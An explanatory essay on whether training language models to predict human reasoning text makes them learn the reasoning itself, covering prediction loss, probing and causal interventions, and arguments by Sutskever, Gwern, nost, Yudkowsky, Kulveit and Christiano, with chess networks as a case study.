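# Whether predicting human reasoning text requires learning the reasoning that produced it

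## What does a language model learn from, and what counts as learning the reasoning?

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Chat systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Their developers first train them to predict existing text, mostly written by people. Much of that text shows people working something out, as in solved exercises, proofs, forum answers and legal opinions. Some researchers argue that a model cannot predict such text well without acquiring the thinking behind it, while others reply that it can get the words right by quite different means. Judging between them requires knowing what the training rewards and what would count as "acquiring the thinking".

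### Tokens, prediction and loss

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, but words in other languages are split into more tokens. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a German title whose 12 words make 27 tokens. Next-token prediction means training a model to give high probability to the next token, given the tokens before it.

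Suppose a page of exercises contains "17 + 25 =" followed by "42", and the model gives "42" a probability of 0.25, with the other 0.75 spread over "43", "32", "41" and everything else. The surprisal of "42", measured in bits, is −log₂(0.25) = 2. It would be 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and 0 bits at a probability of 1. Each halving of the probability adds a bit, so a probability of 1/1,024 would give 10 bits. The loss is the average surprisal over all the tokens. If three successive tokens have surprisals of 2, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, the loss over the three is 1 bit per token.

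Training lowers the loss through small corrections. For each parameter (an adjustable number in the model), an algorithm called gradient descent calculates whether raising or lowering it would have made the correct token more probable, then shifts it slightly in that direction. At the next position, the model again receives the true text so far, even if its previous prediction was wrong.

The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, not on how the model computed that probability. A model that adds and a model that has memorised the answer have the same loss of 2 bits if both give the correct answer, "42", a probability of 0.25. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes this point by comparing training to evolution, which selected human brains for survival and reproduction, although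 a person doing a sum thinks about carrying the one. The essay also cites Anthropic's study of how Claude predicts line breaks. Claude's network represents the position in the line along a helix in a six-dimensional space, and compares such quantities by, in effect, rotating the curves. Training on next-token prediction produced that mechanism, but nobody could have deduced it from the definition of the loss.

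### The forward pass

The model is a neural network, a large arrangement of simple arithmetic units in layers. Each token enters as a list of numbers, often about a thousand long. In each layer, the attention part moves information between positions in the text, for example from the 17 and the 25 to the "=" sign. The other part transforms the numbers at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describes the standard design as a shared channel, in which each part reads the running total at its position and adds its own result. The state after any layer therefore equals the input plus everything the layers so far have contributed, which lets researchers record or alter one contribution at a time.

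A forward pass is one trip through all of a model's layers, from tokens to probabilities. The number of layers is fixed, so the model has the same number of steps to compute the answer to a sum as to predict the word "the".

To generate text, the software runs a forward pass, picks a token (the most probable one, or a random draw weighted by the probabilities), appends it to the text, and repeats the process on the longer text until it picks a special end token. Whatever the model has written is therefore part of the input to later passes. If it writes "7 + 5 = 12, carry 1" before its answer, it can use those tokens to produce the answer. Steps that a model writes before its answer are called a chain of thought.

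### Pretraining and post-training

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token in a very large body of mostly human text. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model with 405 billion parameters, was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Jurafsky and Martin compare pretraining to a game described in 1951 by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, in which a player guesses a hidden text letter by letter and is told the right letter after each miss. In pretraining, the correction changes the model's parameters. Much of what the model learns this way is grammar and fact, but the text also contains lines such as "The square root of 4 is 2", where predicting the "2" well takes some mathematics or a memory of the answer.

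After pretraining, a model mostly just continues text. When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it replied with a similar request about the theory of gravity, which is a reasonable guess at what comes next in a list of requests. The later stages of training, called post-training, turn such a model into an assistant. Developers train it on example instructions with good responses, still by next-token prediction. They also train it to favour responses that people or other models have ranked higher. Finally, they give it problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and similar fields, and reinforce the responses that turn out correct, whether or not they match anything a person wrote. A finished model's skill is therefore weak evidence about what prediction alone taught it.

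### Four senses of "learning the reasoning"

Ana and Ben both write "17 + 25 = 42". Ana adds 7 and 5, gets 12, writes down the 2 and carries the 1, then adds 1, 2 and the carried 1 to get 4. Ben rounds 17 up to 20, adds 25 to get 45, and takes off the extra 3. A model that trains on lines like theirs could learn the reasoning in any of these senses:

- (a) The same probabilities over the words. After "17 + 25 =" the model gives "42" the probability that it really has in such text, and does the same for the slips. Ana writes 32 when she forgets the carry. Ben writes 45 when he forgets to take off the 3.
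- (b) Internal quantities that match the steps. Something in the model's activity differs between sums where Ana would carry and sums where she would not, or something tracks Ben's intermediate total of 45.
- (c) The same procedure. A procedure is a sequence of operations on intermediate quantities that gives the right answer for every input of a kind. In this sense the model has a carry, and its answer is 42 instead of 32 because of that carry.
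- (d) The procedure that the writer used. The model carries where it predicts Ana and rounds where it predicts Ben. If it carries for both, it has learned a sound way to add, and has missed the thinking behind Ben's line.

Later items on the list demand more of the model's internal workings, but a model can satisfy a later item without satisfying an earlier one. A program that always carries correctly satisfies (c) but fails (a), because it assigns zero probability to 32, which Ana sometimes writes.

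### Behaviour on new inputs

Sense (a) is about outputs, so we test it by trying the model on inputs it was not trained on. There are 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another. A model that had stored all the answers would match a model that can add on every one of these sums, but it would have no answer for 117 + 225. Its table is an extreme case of a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answer on many inputs without computing the quantities the procedure uses. Shortcuts tend to fail on out-of-distribution inputs, which differ in kind from the training data, as longer sums do here.

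Success on such inputs rules out the table, but it does not show whether the model is carrying or rounding, since both methods work on three digits as well as on two. More generally, Barez and colleagues write that two models with identical input–output behaviour "may implement radically different computations".

The same goes for much harder problems. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof is a library of some 17 million lines of code, and Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. No earlier text contained the proof, so retrieval cannot fully explain Claude's contribution.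 Computer checking establishes that the proof is correct, but not how it was found. Human experts can unpack an AI's proof, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports of a related result, but they then learn why the theorem holds, not how the AI reached it. Senses (b), (c) and (d) need other evidence, because they concern which quantities the network computed on the way, whether those quantities produced the result, and whether a mathematician would have taken the same route.

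### Probes

Researchers usually test for sense (b) with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a quantity off a model's internal activity. To look for Ana's carry, they would run the model on a few thousand sums, record the activity at some layer, label each sum "carry" or "no carry", and train the probe on part of the records. If the probe then labels the remaining sums correctly, the activity contains information about the carry.

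A simple probe can find the carry in a model's activity even if the model never carried. In any sum of two numbers, a carry out of the units column occurs exactly when the last digit of the answer is smaller than the last digit of either number. There is a carry in 17 + 25 = 42, where 2 is less than 7, but not in 12 + 25 = 37, where 7 is greater than 2. If a model looked up its answers in a stored table and its activity held these last digits as plain magnitudes, the probe would still find the carry every time. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls this perhaps the most important concern about probing, because a probe measures what can be predicted from a representation and does not show whether the model uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses for other methods to confirm.

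A powerful probe brings a further trouble, because it may do the sum itself. From the digits 7 and 5 it can work out that there is a carry, even if the model never did. One safeguard is a control task, in which researchers give the inputs random labels and train the same kind of probe on those. A probe that scores 97% on the carry and 55% on random labels has found something in the model's activity; one that scores 97% and 95% may simply be good at memorising. (The percentages are invented for illustration.)

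Sources differ on how to interpret a failed probe. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats the failure of all attempted probes as strong evidence that the information is missing, though later findings could overturn it. Barez and colleagues list inferring absence from low accuracy among the improper uses of probing, since the probe may have been too simple to find the information. These positions are closer than they seem, because one failed probe is weak evidence of absence, while many failures with different kinds of probes are somewhat stronger evidence.

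### Causal interventions

Sense (c) requires that the quantities cause the answer, and the direct way to test this is to change them. A causal intervention alters a model's internal activity or its written steps to see whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts.

The most informative version is the interchange intervention, which copies activity from one run into another. Suppose we run the model on 17 + 25, which has a carry, and on 11 + 23, which has none. We copy the activity that seems to hold the carry from the second run into the first, change nothing else and let the forward pass finish. Ana's procedure with its carry set to zero gives 32. If the model now answers 32, it was using that activity as the carry. If it still answers 42, either it wasn't using that activity to get the answer, or it used a second copy of the carry elsewhere.

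A different swap tests for Ben's procedure. In 18 + 33, his rounded total is 20 + 33 = 53. If a model uses his procedure, putting that 53 into its run on 17 + 25, where the amount to take off is still 3, should change the answer to 50. We wouldn't expect 50 from a model that carries, so the two swaps can distinguish procedures that give the same answer to every ordinary sum.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) uses this idea to define when a system implements a computation. Under some translation between the two, interventions on the system and on the computation must have the same effects. The two must therefore match in what would happen under changes as well as in what does happen. In practice, the match is a matter of degree. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), a study of the language model Alpaca, scores a proposed algorithm by how often it gives the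 same output as the network after a swap.

The translation depends on someone choosing which activity corresponds to the carry, and with enough freedom in that choice, almost anything will fit. According to Barez and colleagues, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) showed that a sufficiently complex translation can match even a network with random, untrained parameters to an algorithm of the researcher's choice. Results are therefore stronger evidence when the translation is simple, such as the linear one used on Alpaca.

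Even a good match is usually partial. Barez and colleagues report that the parts of a network researchers isolate typically account for 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. They also distinguish parts that are necessary for the behaviour (removing them degrades it) from parts that are sufficient (they reproduce it with the rest of the network disabled). Networks often hold the same information in several places, so if a model still answered 42 after researchers erased one copy of the carry, that would not prove that it ignores carries.

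Experimenters can apply the same logic to a model's written steps, which takes less equipment. If a model writes "carry 1" before its answer, an experimenter can change that to "carry 0" and see whether the answer becomes 32.

### Comparison with people

Experiments on the model alone cannot establish sense (d), because half of the claim is about Ana and Ben. Researchers cannot swap quantities in a person's head as they can in a network, so they rely on indirect signs such as mistakes, response times and what people say they did. An answer of 32 suggests a forgotten carry, and 45 suggests a forgotten correction. A person who carries should slow down on sums that need a carry, and a person who rounds should slow down on numbers far from a round one. Once researchers have this evidence about the writer, they can intervene on the model to test whether it uses the same method.

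Whether a model can learn the reasoning depends largely on what people wrote down. If Ana and Ben never make mistakes and never show their work, their lines are identical, and a model trained only on those lines has no evidence that they used two different procedures.

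## Why would predicting reasoning text require reasoning?

Ana sometimes forgets to carry and Ben sometimes forgets to take off the 3, so what they write depends on how they add. A model that took account of this would predict their lines better than one that did not. The argument that prediction teaches reasoning extends the point from sums to everything people write:

1. What people write depends on what they think, including their latent thoughts, the steps that never appear in the text.
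2. Where the next token depends on the thinking, a predictor that ignores the thinking gets the probabilities wrong and pays for it in extra loss.
3. Training lowers the loss.
4. So enough training gives the model the thinking.

Premise 2 is about perfect prediction. The average loss L of any predictor has two parts:

L = H + D

H is the entropy of the text, the surprise that remains even when a predictor knows the true probability of every next token given the text so far. D is the extra surprise that comes from having the wrong probabilities, and it is zero only if they are all right. A predictor that ignores relevant thinking gets some of these probabilities wrong, so its D is above zero, though the premise doesn't imply by how much.

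It also applies only where the earlier text contains enough information to work out the reasoning. For example, "17 + 25 =" determines 42. But if a novelist picks the murderer by tossing a coin and plants no clues, reasoning won't help a reader predict the name, and that uncertainty is part of H.

Premise 3 is about real training, and the evidence for it is very good. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) reviews the finding that loss falls predictably, along a curve called a power law, as developers increase model size, data or computation. But a falling loss does not guarantee that training ever removes the part of D that comes from ignoring the thinking. The conclusion follows only if training does remove that part and no other process would give the same probabilities.

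### The detective and the professor

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, gave the best-known version of the argument in March 2023, the day after GPT-4 was released. Thompson (2023) published a transcript of the talk, an onstage conversation with NVIDIA's head, Jensen Huang, in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*. Sutskever said that a network that predicts text well learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". He then asked the audience to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together to name the culprit, and the model has to predict the name. Sutskever argued that the better a model predicts it, the better it understands the book.

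Huang, not Sutskever, said that naming the murderer takes "a fair amount of reasoning" and asked how a model could have learned it. Sutskever's answer was more cautious than the example. He said that reasoning was not a very well-defined concept and that the networks might have a limitation that could be addressed by asking them to think out loud. He added that it remained to be seen how far the basic network would go.

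The novel illustrates premise 2 well, but it is a poor guide to how much solving the mystery lowers the loss. With six equally likely suspects, guessing gives a loss of log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, on one token of a book that might have 100,000. A reader can also do better than chance without following the plot, for example by always choosing the most helpful guest as the culprit.

Sutskever's confidence came partly from a 2017 experiment in which his colleague Alec Radford trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews, 82 million of them according to The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over*. Radford found that the activity of a single unit tracked whether the review was favourable, though nobody had trained the network to detect this. Angry reviewers choose different words from happy ones, so detecting the writer's mood helps predict the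 next character. This is evidence that a network trained to predict text can learn to detect a hidden cause of that text. But mood is a single quantity that stays fairly constant through a review, while a chain of reasoning has many steps that depend on each other.

In another interview that year, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever made a stronger claim. He said that a model has to understand "the underlying reality" that produced the next token to predict it well, and that it could deduce people's thoughts, feelings and ideas from what they write. He was answering the objection that a model trained to imitate people can at best equal them. He argued that one could ask a good enough model what a person of great insight would do, even if no such person exists. This further assumes that what the model learns from ordinary people's writing carries over to the imaginary person, since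 training includes no text by that person to correct the model's guesses.

In *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, use a different example. They describe a transcript in which a student asks an old physics professor a question and the professor thinks in silence before answering. To predict the answer, a model has to predict the silent thoughts, which requires predicting how the professor will understand the question, what the professor knows and how the professor will apply that knowledge. They conclude that a model that can predict a novel answer the first time it appears must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

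This claim about ability is hard to deny, since anyone with such a model could ask it new questions and read off the professor's answers. Whether predicting the professor is harder than being the professor is a separate question. But the claim applies only if the model meets the "if" condition. A model that recognises the topic and gives the right answer a probability of 5% has a much lower loss than a model that knows no physics, but it does not meet that condition. The example also covers only pretraining, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that developers have trained models on more than prediction since the first GPT-3.

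### Gwern's stages of learning

The essayist Gwern gave the argument its most detailed form in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), after the release of GPT-3. The essay follows a model through training and estimates its loss at each stage, in bits per character instead of bits per token.

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has picked up |
|---|---|
| 8 | nothing: it treats every possible byte as equally likely |
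| about 5 | how often letters and spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | which words exist, and how punctuation works |
| a little under 3 | which words tend to occur near each other |
| about 2 | enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | enough to sound human for a few sentences |
| about 0.7 | as much as a human reader |

Gwern based these numbers on watching small networks that predict one character at a time, and says in a footnote that they are inexact and only for illustration. The pattern matters more than the values. Crude regularities save whole bits because they help with every character, while subtler ones each save very little on average because they rarely help.

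Gwern's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that knows nothing about names and pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds 1 bit of loss that a model could almost entirely avoid by knowing Janelle is a woman's name. Any human reader would notice the wrong pronoun, yet Gwern puts the difference at less than 0.02 bits per character. This is consistent with spreading 1 bit over the sentence's 73 characters, which gives about 0.014. Some errors are rarer still, as when a model describes someone as alive and ten sentences later as dead, or has a character do something physically impossible. Gwern estimates that these add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

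Gwern estimated that more than 0.4 bits separated the best models of the time from people. Gwern thought this gap contained everything the models still got wrong, such as cause and effect, logic, and the schemes of a dozen guests at a dinner party, and wrote that "the last bits are deepest". Gwern quotes an earlier form of this idea from Collobert and colleagues, who asked in 2011 whether a model could learn grammar and the nature of the world from the 0.2 bits per character that then separated people from simple statistics of letter sequences.

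A model close to human performance still has many obscure names, dates and spelling habits to learn, and learning them also lowers the loss. Deep abilities may therefore account for some of the last reductions in loss, but not most of them.

### A loss calculation

Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the result of a calculation, such as the total at the bottom of an invoice. A shortcut gives the correct token a probability of 0.5. The procedure gives it 0.99, which leaves a little room for slips by the writer. (The numbers are invented.)

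- With the shortcut, the surprisal of the token is −log₂(0.5) = 1 bit.
- With the procedure, it is −log₂(0.99) ≈ 0.01 bits, so the procedure saves about 0.99 bits on that token.
- Averaged over all tokens, the saving is 0.99/10,000 ≈ 0.0001 bits per token.
- Over ten trillion tokens of training text, it comes to about a billion bits.

A researcher would see the 0.0001 as a drop in the loss, for example from 1.5 bits per token to 1.4999, when the model learned to calculate. If two models' surprisals on the same token typically differ by about a bit in either direction, chance variation in the average difference shrinks to 0.0001 bits only after about 100 million test tokens. So a model could learn to calculate, or fail to, without anyone noticing from the loss. A test made up only of invoice totals would quickly show whether it had learned, because learning to calculate lowers the loss there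 by almost a full bit per token.

The procedure reduces total surprisal by a billion bits over the whole of training. Loss also measures compression, since software can use a model's probabilities to store a text in about as many bits as its total surprisal. With the procedure, the ten trillion tokens therefore take up about 125 megabytes less. A program that adds takes up a tiny fraction of that, so the procedure saves far more space than it uses. A table of answers would need another entry for every new pair of numbers.

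However, gradient descent never does this accounting, because it works on one batch of text at a time. In a batch of ten million tokens, about 1,000 would be results of calculations, and there would be a million such batches. If the corrections from those tokens keep pointing the same way, they can add up to a procedure, but they compete with corrections from the other 9,999,000 tokens in each batch, most of which have nothing to do with arithmetic.

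Developers can also change the frequency of one in 10,000, because they choose the text. If one token in 100 were the result of a calculation, the saving would rise to about 0.01 bits per token. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) provides some evidence that the choice of text matters. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of each year's public data and each year's public training methods from 2019 to 2025. The better data improved results on ten fairly easy benchmarks as much as a 12-fold increase in computation would have, and the better methods as much as a 3.7-fold increase. They compared whole collections of text, so their result does not show how much of the gain came from text with more reasoning in it.

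### The sliver of loss

In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the blogger nost (2021) accepts most of the argument but rejects its practical conclusion. nost grants that the loss will keep falling, possibly all the way to the entropy of text, and that a model that reached that point would have a large share of all human abilities. But this doesn't establish how soon that would happen. Most of the abilities people care about might appear only with the last tiny reduction in loss before it reaches the entropy. Forecasts based on the loss would be useful if reaching those abilities took ten times more computation, but not if it took 10^100 times more.

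A saving can be small without being hard to reach. In the fit that Gwern takes from the GPT-3 paper, loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.048. Ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 10%, and a thousand times lowers it by about 28%. At a loss of 1.5 bits, an improvement of 0.0001 bits takes only about 0.14% more computation. But thousands of other things also save 0.0001 bits, and the model may learn those first. The real disagreement between nost and the enthusiasts is about the order of learning. Gwern's slogan supports nost's side, because if the deepest bits come last, they are also the ones that training is most likely to miss.

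Another reason to expect delay is that raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 reduces the loss by one bit, slightly more than raising it from 0.5 to 0.99 does. nost observes that a model with limited capacity therefore gains most by improving at whatever it does worst, and tends to become passable at everything before it becomes good at anything.

As evidence, nost pointed out that on most benchmark tasks GPT-3 did only about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had received extra training on each task. nost had also read tens of thousands of text samples from models of several sizes. In one sample, GPT-3 summarized a Harry Potter film and had Bellatrix kill Dumbledore, who later turned up in the hospital wing. Gwern had estimated this kind of error at under a ten-thousandth of a bit. nost expected larger models to go longer between such failures without becoming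 "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. By the time of publication, nost no longer endorsed every claim in the essay and had added a note on early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, which showed some abilities appearing suddenly in models of around 100 billion parameters.

Gwern had similar doubts. Gwern thought the argument was "logically impeccable" but had never found it convincing, and it felt too much like a magic trick. Logical reasoning might leave so faint a trace in text that a model would need more text than exists to learn it. The models might be far too small or have the wrong design. Or they might train well but use all their capacity to absorb more facts and never learn to reason. Gwern was persuaded by GPT-3's performance rather than by a better version of the argument. Even then, Gwern knew of nobody who had quantitatively predicted what GPT-3 would be able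 to do at its level of loss, or who could say what new abilities the next reduction in loss would bring.

### What scaling has shown since

The loss has kept falling. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code held out of training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presents them with a modern version of the thesis, which is that the many methods of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. The published losses use natural logarithms, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, so dividing them by 0.693 gives bits. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 1.43 bits per token and GPT-4 about 1.31. According to Pachocki's figures, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a later model with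 a loss of about 1.10 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

The loss fell by about 0.2 bits from GPT-4 to that later model, some 2,000 times the saving in the invoice example. So the abilities that nost thought might be out of reach appeared while the loss was still falling measurably. The prediction that larger models would not be smarter than GPT-3 in any new way was wrong.

Loss on mathematical reasoning has fallen too. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports results for four models from the AI company Magic, the largest trained with 1,000 times the computation of the smallest. Between the smallest and largest models, loss on held-out mathematical reasoning fell 34%, from 0.890 to 0.587 bits per byte of text, compared with 27% on research papers and 21% on private code. At least in these tests, prediction of mathematical reasoning improved alongside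 prediction of other text. But worked solutions also contain set phrases and standard layouts, and the averages do not separate gains on those from gains on the tokens where someone had to work something out.

It is also hard to tell how much of the new ability came from prediction. GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates that, at a fixed pretraining loss, open reasoning models still improve over time at about half the rate of the best open models. However, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with a lower pretraining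 loss can do more without writing out any reasoning. That fits the idea that prediction builds some of the ability into the forward pass, though these models also had further training.

Sutskever had become more doubtful by November 2025, when he spoke to Patel again for *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He still described the training text as "the whole world as projected by people onto text", but he said the supply was finite and did not believe that a hundred times the scale would transform everything. Above all, he thought models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows much less, he said, but knows it more deeply and does not make the models' mistakes.

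The argument's conclusion is open to doubt even if all its premises are true. A model trained on trillions of tokens has had many examples of most common kinds of problem in its training data. It may be able to predict the next solution with less thinking than a person who had seen only a few examples would need.

OpenAI's figures do not settle whether Sutskever was right about scale. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by roughly 0.03 bits per token a year from 2022 to February 2026 and has fallen about seven times faster since, at roughly 0.23. Raschka takes the figures as confirmation that pretraining has not reached a plateau, but would like to see the losses plotted against computation instead of dates. If better methods, and not just bigger training runs, lowered the loss, that would fit Sutskever's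 forecast of a return to research fairly well. Testing his complaint about generalisation would require problems unlike anything in the training text.

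## Is predicting a reasoner harder or easier than being one?

Predicting a physics professor's answers may be harder or easier than producing them. It may be harder because the professor only has to give an answer, while the model has to work out which answer the professor will give. But the model may also be able to reach the professor's conclusion without going through all the same steps, which would make prediction easier. There are clear examples of both, and people have used them to argue about how trained models think.

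### Text that is harder to predict than to write

Yudkowsky argued in an essay about GPT-4 that predicting a reasoner is harder than being one. Like Sutskever, he was disputing the belief that a model that imitates people cannot surpass them. One commenter had heard this belief from skilled Google engineers, who dropped it when they heard Yudkowsky's example of hashes.

Predicting text can be harder than producing it. A hash function, for example, turns a text into a short string of characters in a fraction of a second, but with a good hash function, the only known way to recover the text is to guess texts and hash each one. Suppose someone uses a few lines of code to hash some texts and make a web page that lists each hash followed by its text. A model predicting the page sees each hash before its text, so it would have to reverse the function to predict the text.

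Yudkowsky's other example of this kind is a list of large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models* (Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024) uses single-digit multiplication to show how the order affects the surprisal of each number. If the 81 multiplications from 1 × 1 to 9 × 9 are equally likely and the factors come first, each factor has a surprisal of log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. The product adds none, so the total is 6.34 bits. If the product comes first, a 12 has a surprisal of 4.34 bits, because 4 of the 81 multiplications give 12. The factors then add 2 bits, because they could be 2 × 6, 3 × 4, 4 × 3 or 6 × 2. The total is again 6.34 bits, because a perfect predictor's total surprisal doesn't depend on the order.

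Real predictors do worse in one direction because factoring large numbers is much harder than multiplying. If a text gives the product of two 300-digit primes and then the smaller prime, a perfect predictor would have no surprisal on that prime, because the product determines it. A predictor that cannot factor would have nearly 1,000 bits of surprisal. Ordinary prose is also slightly harder to predict in reverse. When Papadopoulos and colleagues trained identical models on normal and reversed text, the loss on reversed text was 0.76% higher in English and 2.65% higher in French.

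Yudkowsky's other examples are about people. Someone can make a mistake without foreseeing it, but a model gets a lower loss if it predicts the mistake. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who knows a person well enough to reproduce their mistakes without being prone to them herself. A writer can also spend an hour on the lyrics for a rap battle, while the model has one forward pass to predict each token. Yudkowsky put that pass at 200 sequential steps for GPT-4, "or however many layers it's got".

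He concluded that GPT-4's training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models ended up thinking as humans do. A predictor need not work like the thing it predicts, just as a person can predict how a flint will chip without behaving like a flint.

### What a limited predictor learns

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that performance on the task isn't limited to human level, but he rejected drawing conclusions from this about how models think. Any real predictor has limited data and computation, and has to use them where they lower the loss most.

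A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will write 52 − 27 = 35. Kulveit argues that the simplest way to predict a systematic error like this is often to emulate the process that led to it, which here means running the pupil's faulty method. Random errors are harder to predict. Suppose Ana forgets to carry in one sum out of ten, and nothing in the text shows when. A model that gives 42 a probability of 0.9 and 32 a probability of 0.1 has an average loss of 0.47 bits on her answers. To do better, it would need to track her attention from moment to moment. Kulveit compares that to predicting lottery numbers, and a model with limited resources would not learn to do it.

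Models that predict human mistakes already exist in chess. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a network design that made the chess engine Leela Chess Zero stronger by over 100 rating points. The same design, trained on human games, predicts people's moves better than any earlier model, so the training target determines whether the network plays strong chess or predicts human play.

Kulveit also objected to comparing the difficulty of a task with the difficulty of being a person. One thing a brain does is predict its sensory input. Doing this perfectly would be as hard as predicting text perfectly, because the person might be looking at data from a particle collider. People haven't become superhuman predictors just because perfect prediction would require it.

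In the hash example, the hash practically determines the text, so in the formula L = H + D, H is close to zero and nearly all the loss is D, the part that training is supposed to remove. But no feasible amount of training will remove it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines information relative to an observer with limited computation. "Time-bounded entropy" is the unpredictability that remains for such an observer. "Epiplexity" is the structure that the observer can learn, measured as the information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data within the observer's computational limit. Hashes have a lot of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, which means they are extremely hard to predict and a model learns almost nothing from trying.

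Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made a similar point with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a trained player that wins a third of the time, as it would by guessing, has clearly not broken the encryption. Against an opponent who chooses at random, guessing gives a loss of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, and a player who cannot break the encryption cannot do better, however long it trains. Christiano accepted that a predictor would be very smart in the limit, but expected AI to transform the world well before then. That leaves open whether models do their best thinking in order to predict human steps or by writing them.

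Yudkowsky answered that he had only been denying that human ability is a ceiling for the models. He agreed that their task isn't harder than every task a brain could be said to perform, and did not think he had claimed it was. His answer works as a defence of the claim about the ceiling, because a single hash is enough to show that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. But it doesn't defend his other claim, which he inferred from the difficulty of the task, that models would probably think unlike humans. That inference holds only if training gets far enough for the superhuman part of the task to shape the model.

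Models can also outperform the people they learn from without solving anything superhumanly hard. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) describes earlier work in which a network trained to predict human chess moves played better than any of the players in its data, partly by averaging out their individual errors. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and the other 60% are split evenly among six worse moves. A good predictor gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each of the others 0.1. A program that always plays the most probable move then gets the position right every time, although most of the players got it wrong.

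### A chess network without search

Chess is also the best place to look for the opposite case, in which a predictor can skip some of the reasoner's work. The reasoner in chess can be a program whose method is known. The engine Stockfish, for example, chooses a move by searching through possible moves, the replies to them, and the replies to those. It scores the positions it reaches and works backwards to find the best first move.

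In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), first titled "Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search", Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained networks to predict the results of this search. They took every position from 10 million human games on the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move, estimating the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken one computer about 24 years. Their largest network, with 270 million parameters and 16 layers, takes a position and a move and predicts which of 128 bands Stockfish's estimate falls into. To play, the program around the network scores each legal move in a separate forward pass and picks the best, without trying out any replies.

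| Player | Search while playing | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, 9 million parameters | no | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Network, 270 million parameters | no | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, with search | yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per move (source of the verdicts) | yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Memorization cannot explain these results, since only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. With a single pass per move, the network nearly matches AlphaZero's search on puzzles. But it fails 4.6% of them, while its teacher, Stockfish, fails 0.2%. Stockfish is also rated 412 points higher, so it should take about 91% of the points in a match between them. Ruoss and colleagues could not say whether larger networks would close the gap. The network was too slow for computer tournaments that limit computation, so it reduces the number of sequential steps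 but not the total computation.

The label "grandmaster" came from a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Against other programs there, the network reached only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games while programs play on, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more than people do. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think the label goes beyond the evidence. Online ratings run well above those from games in person, and nobody has tested these networks in slow games. They prefer "master", which is still a high level for a player that doesn't search.

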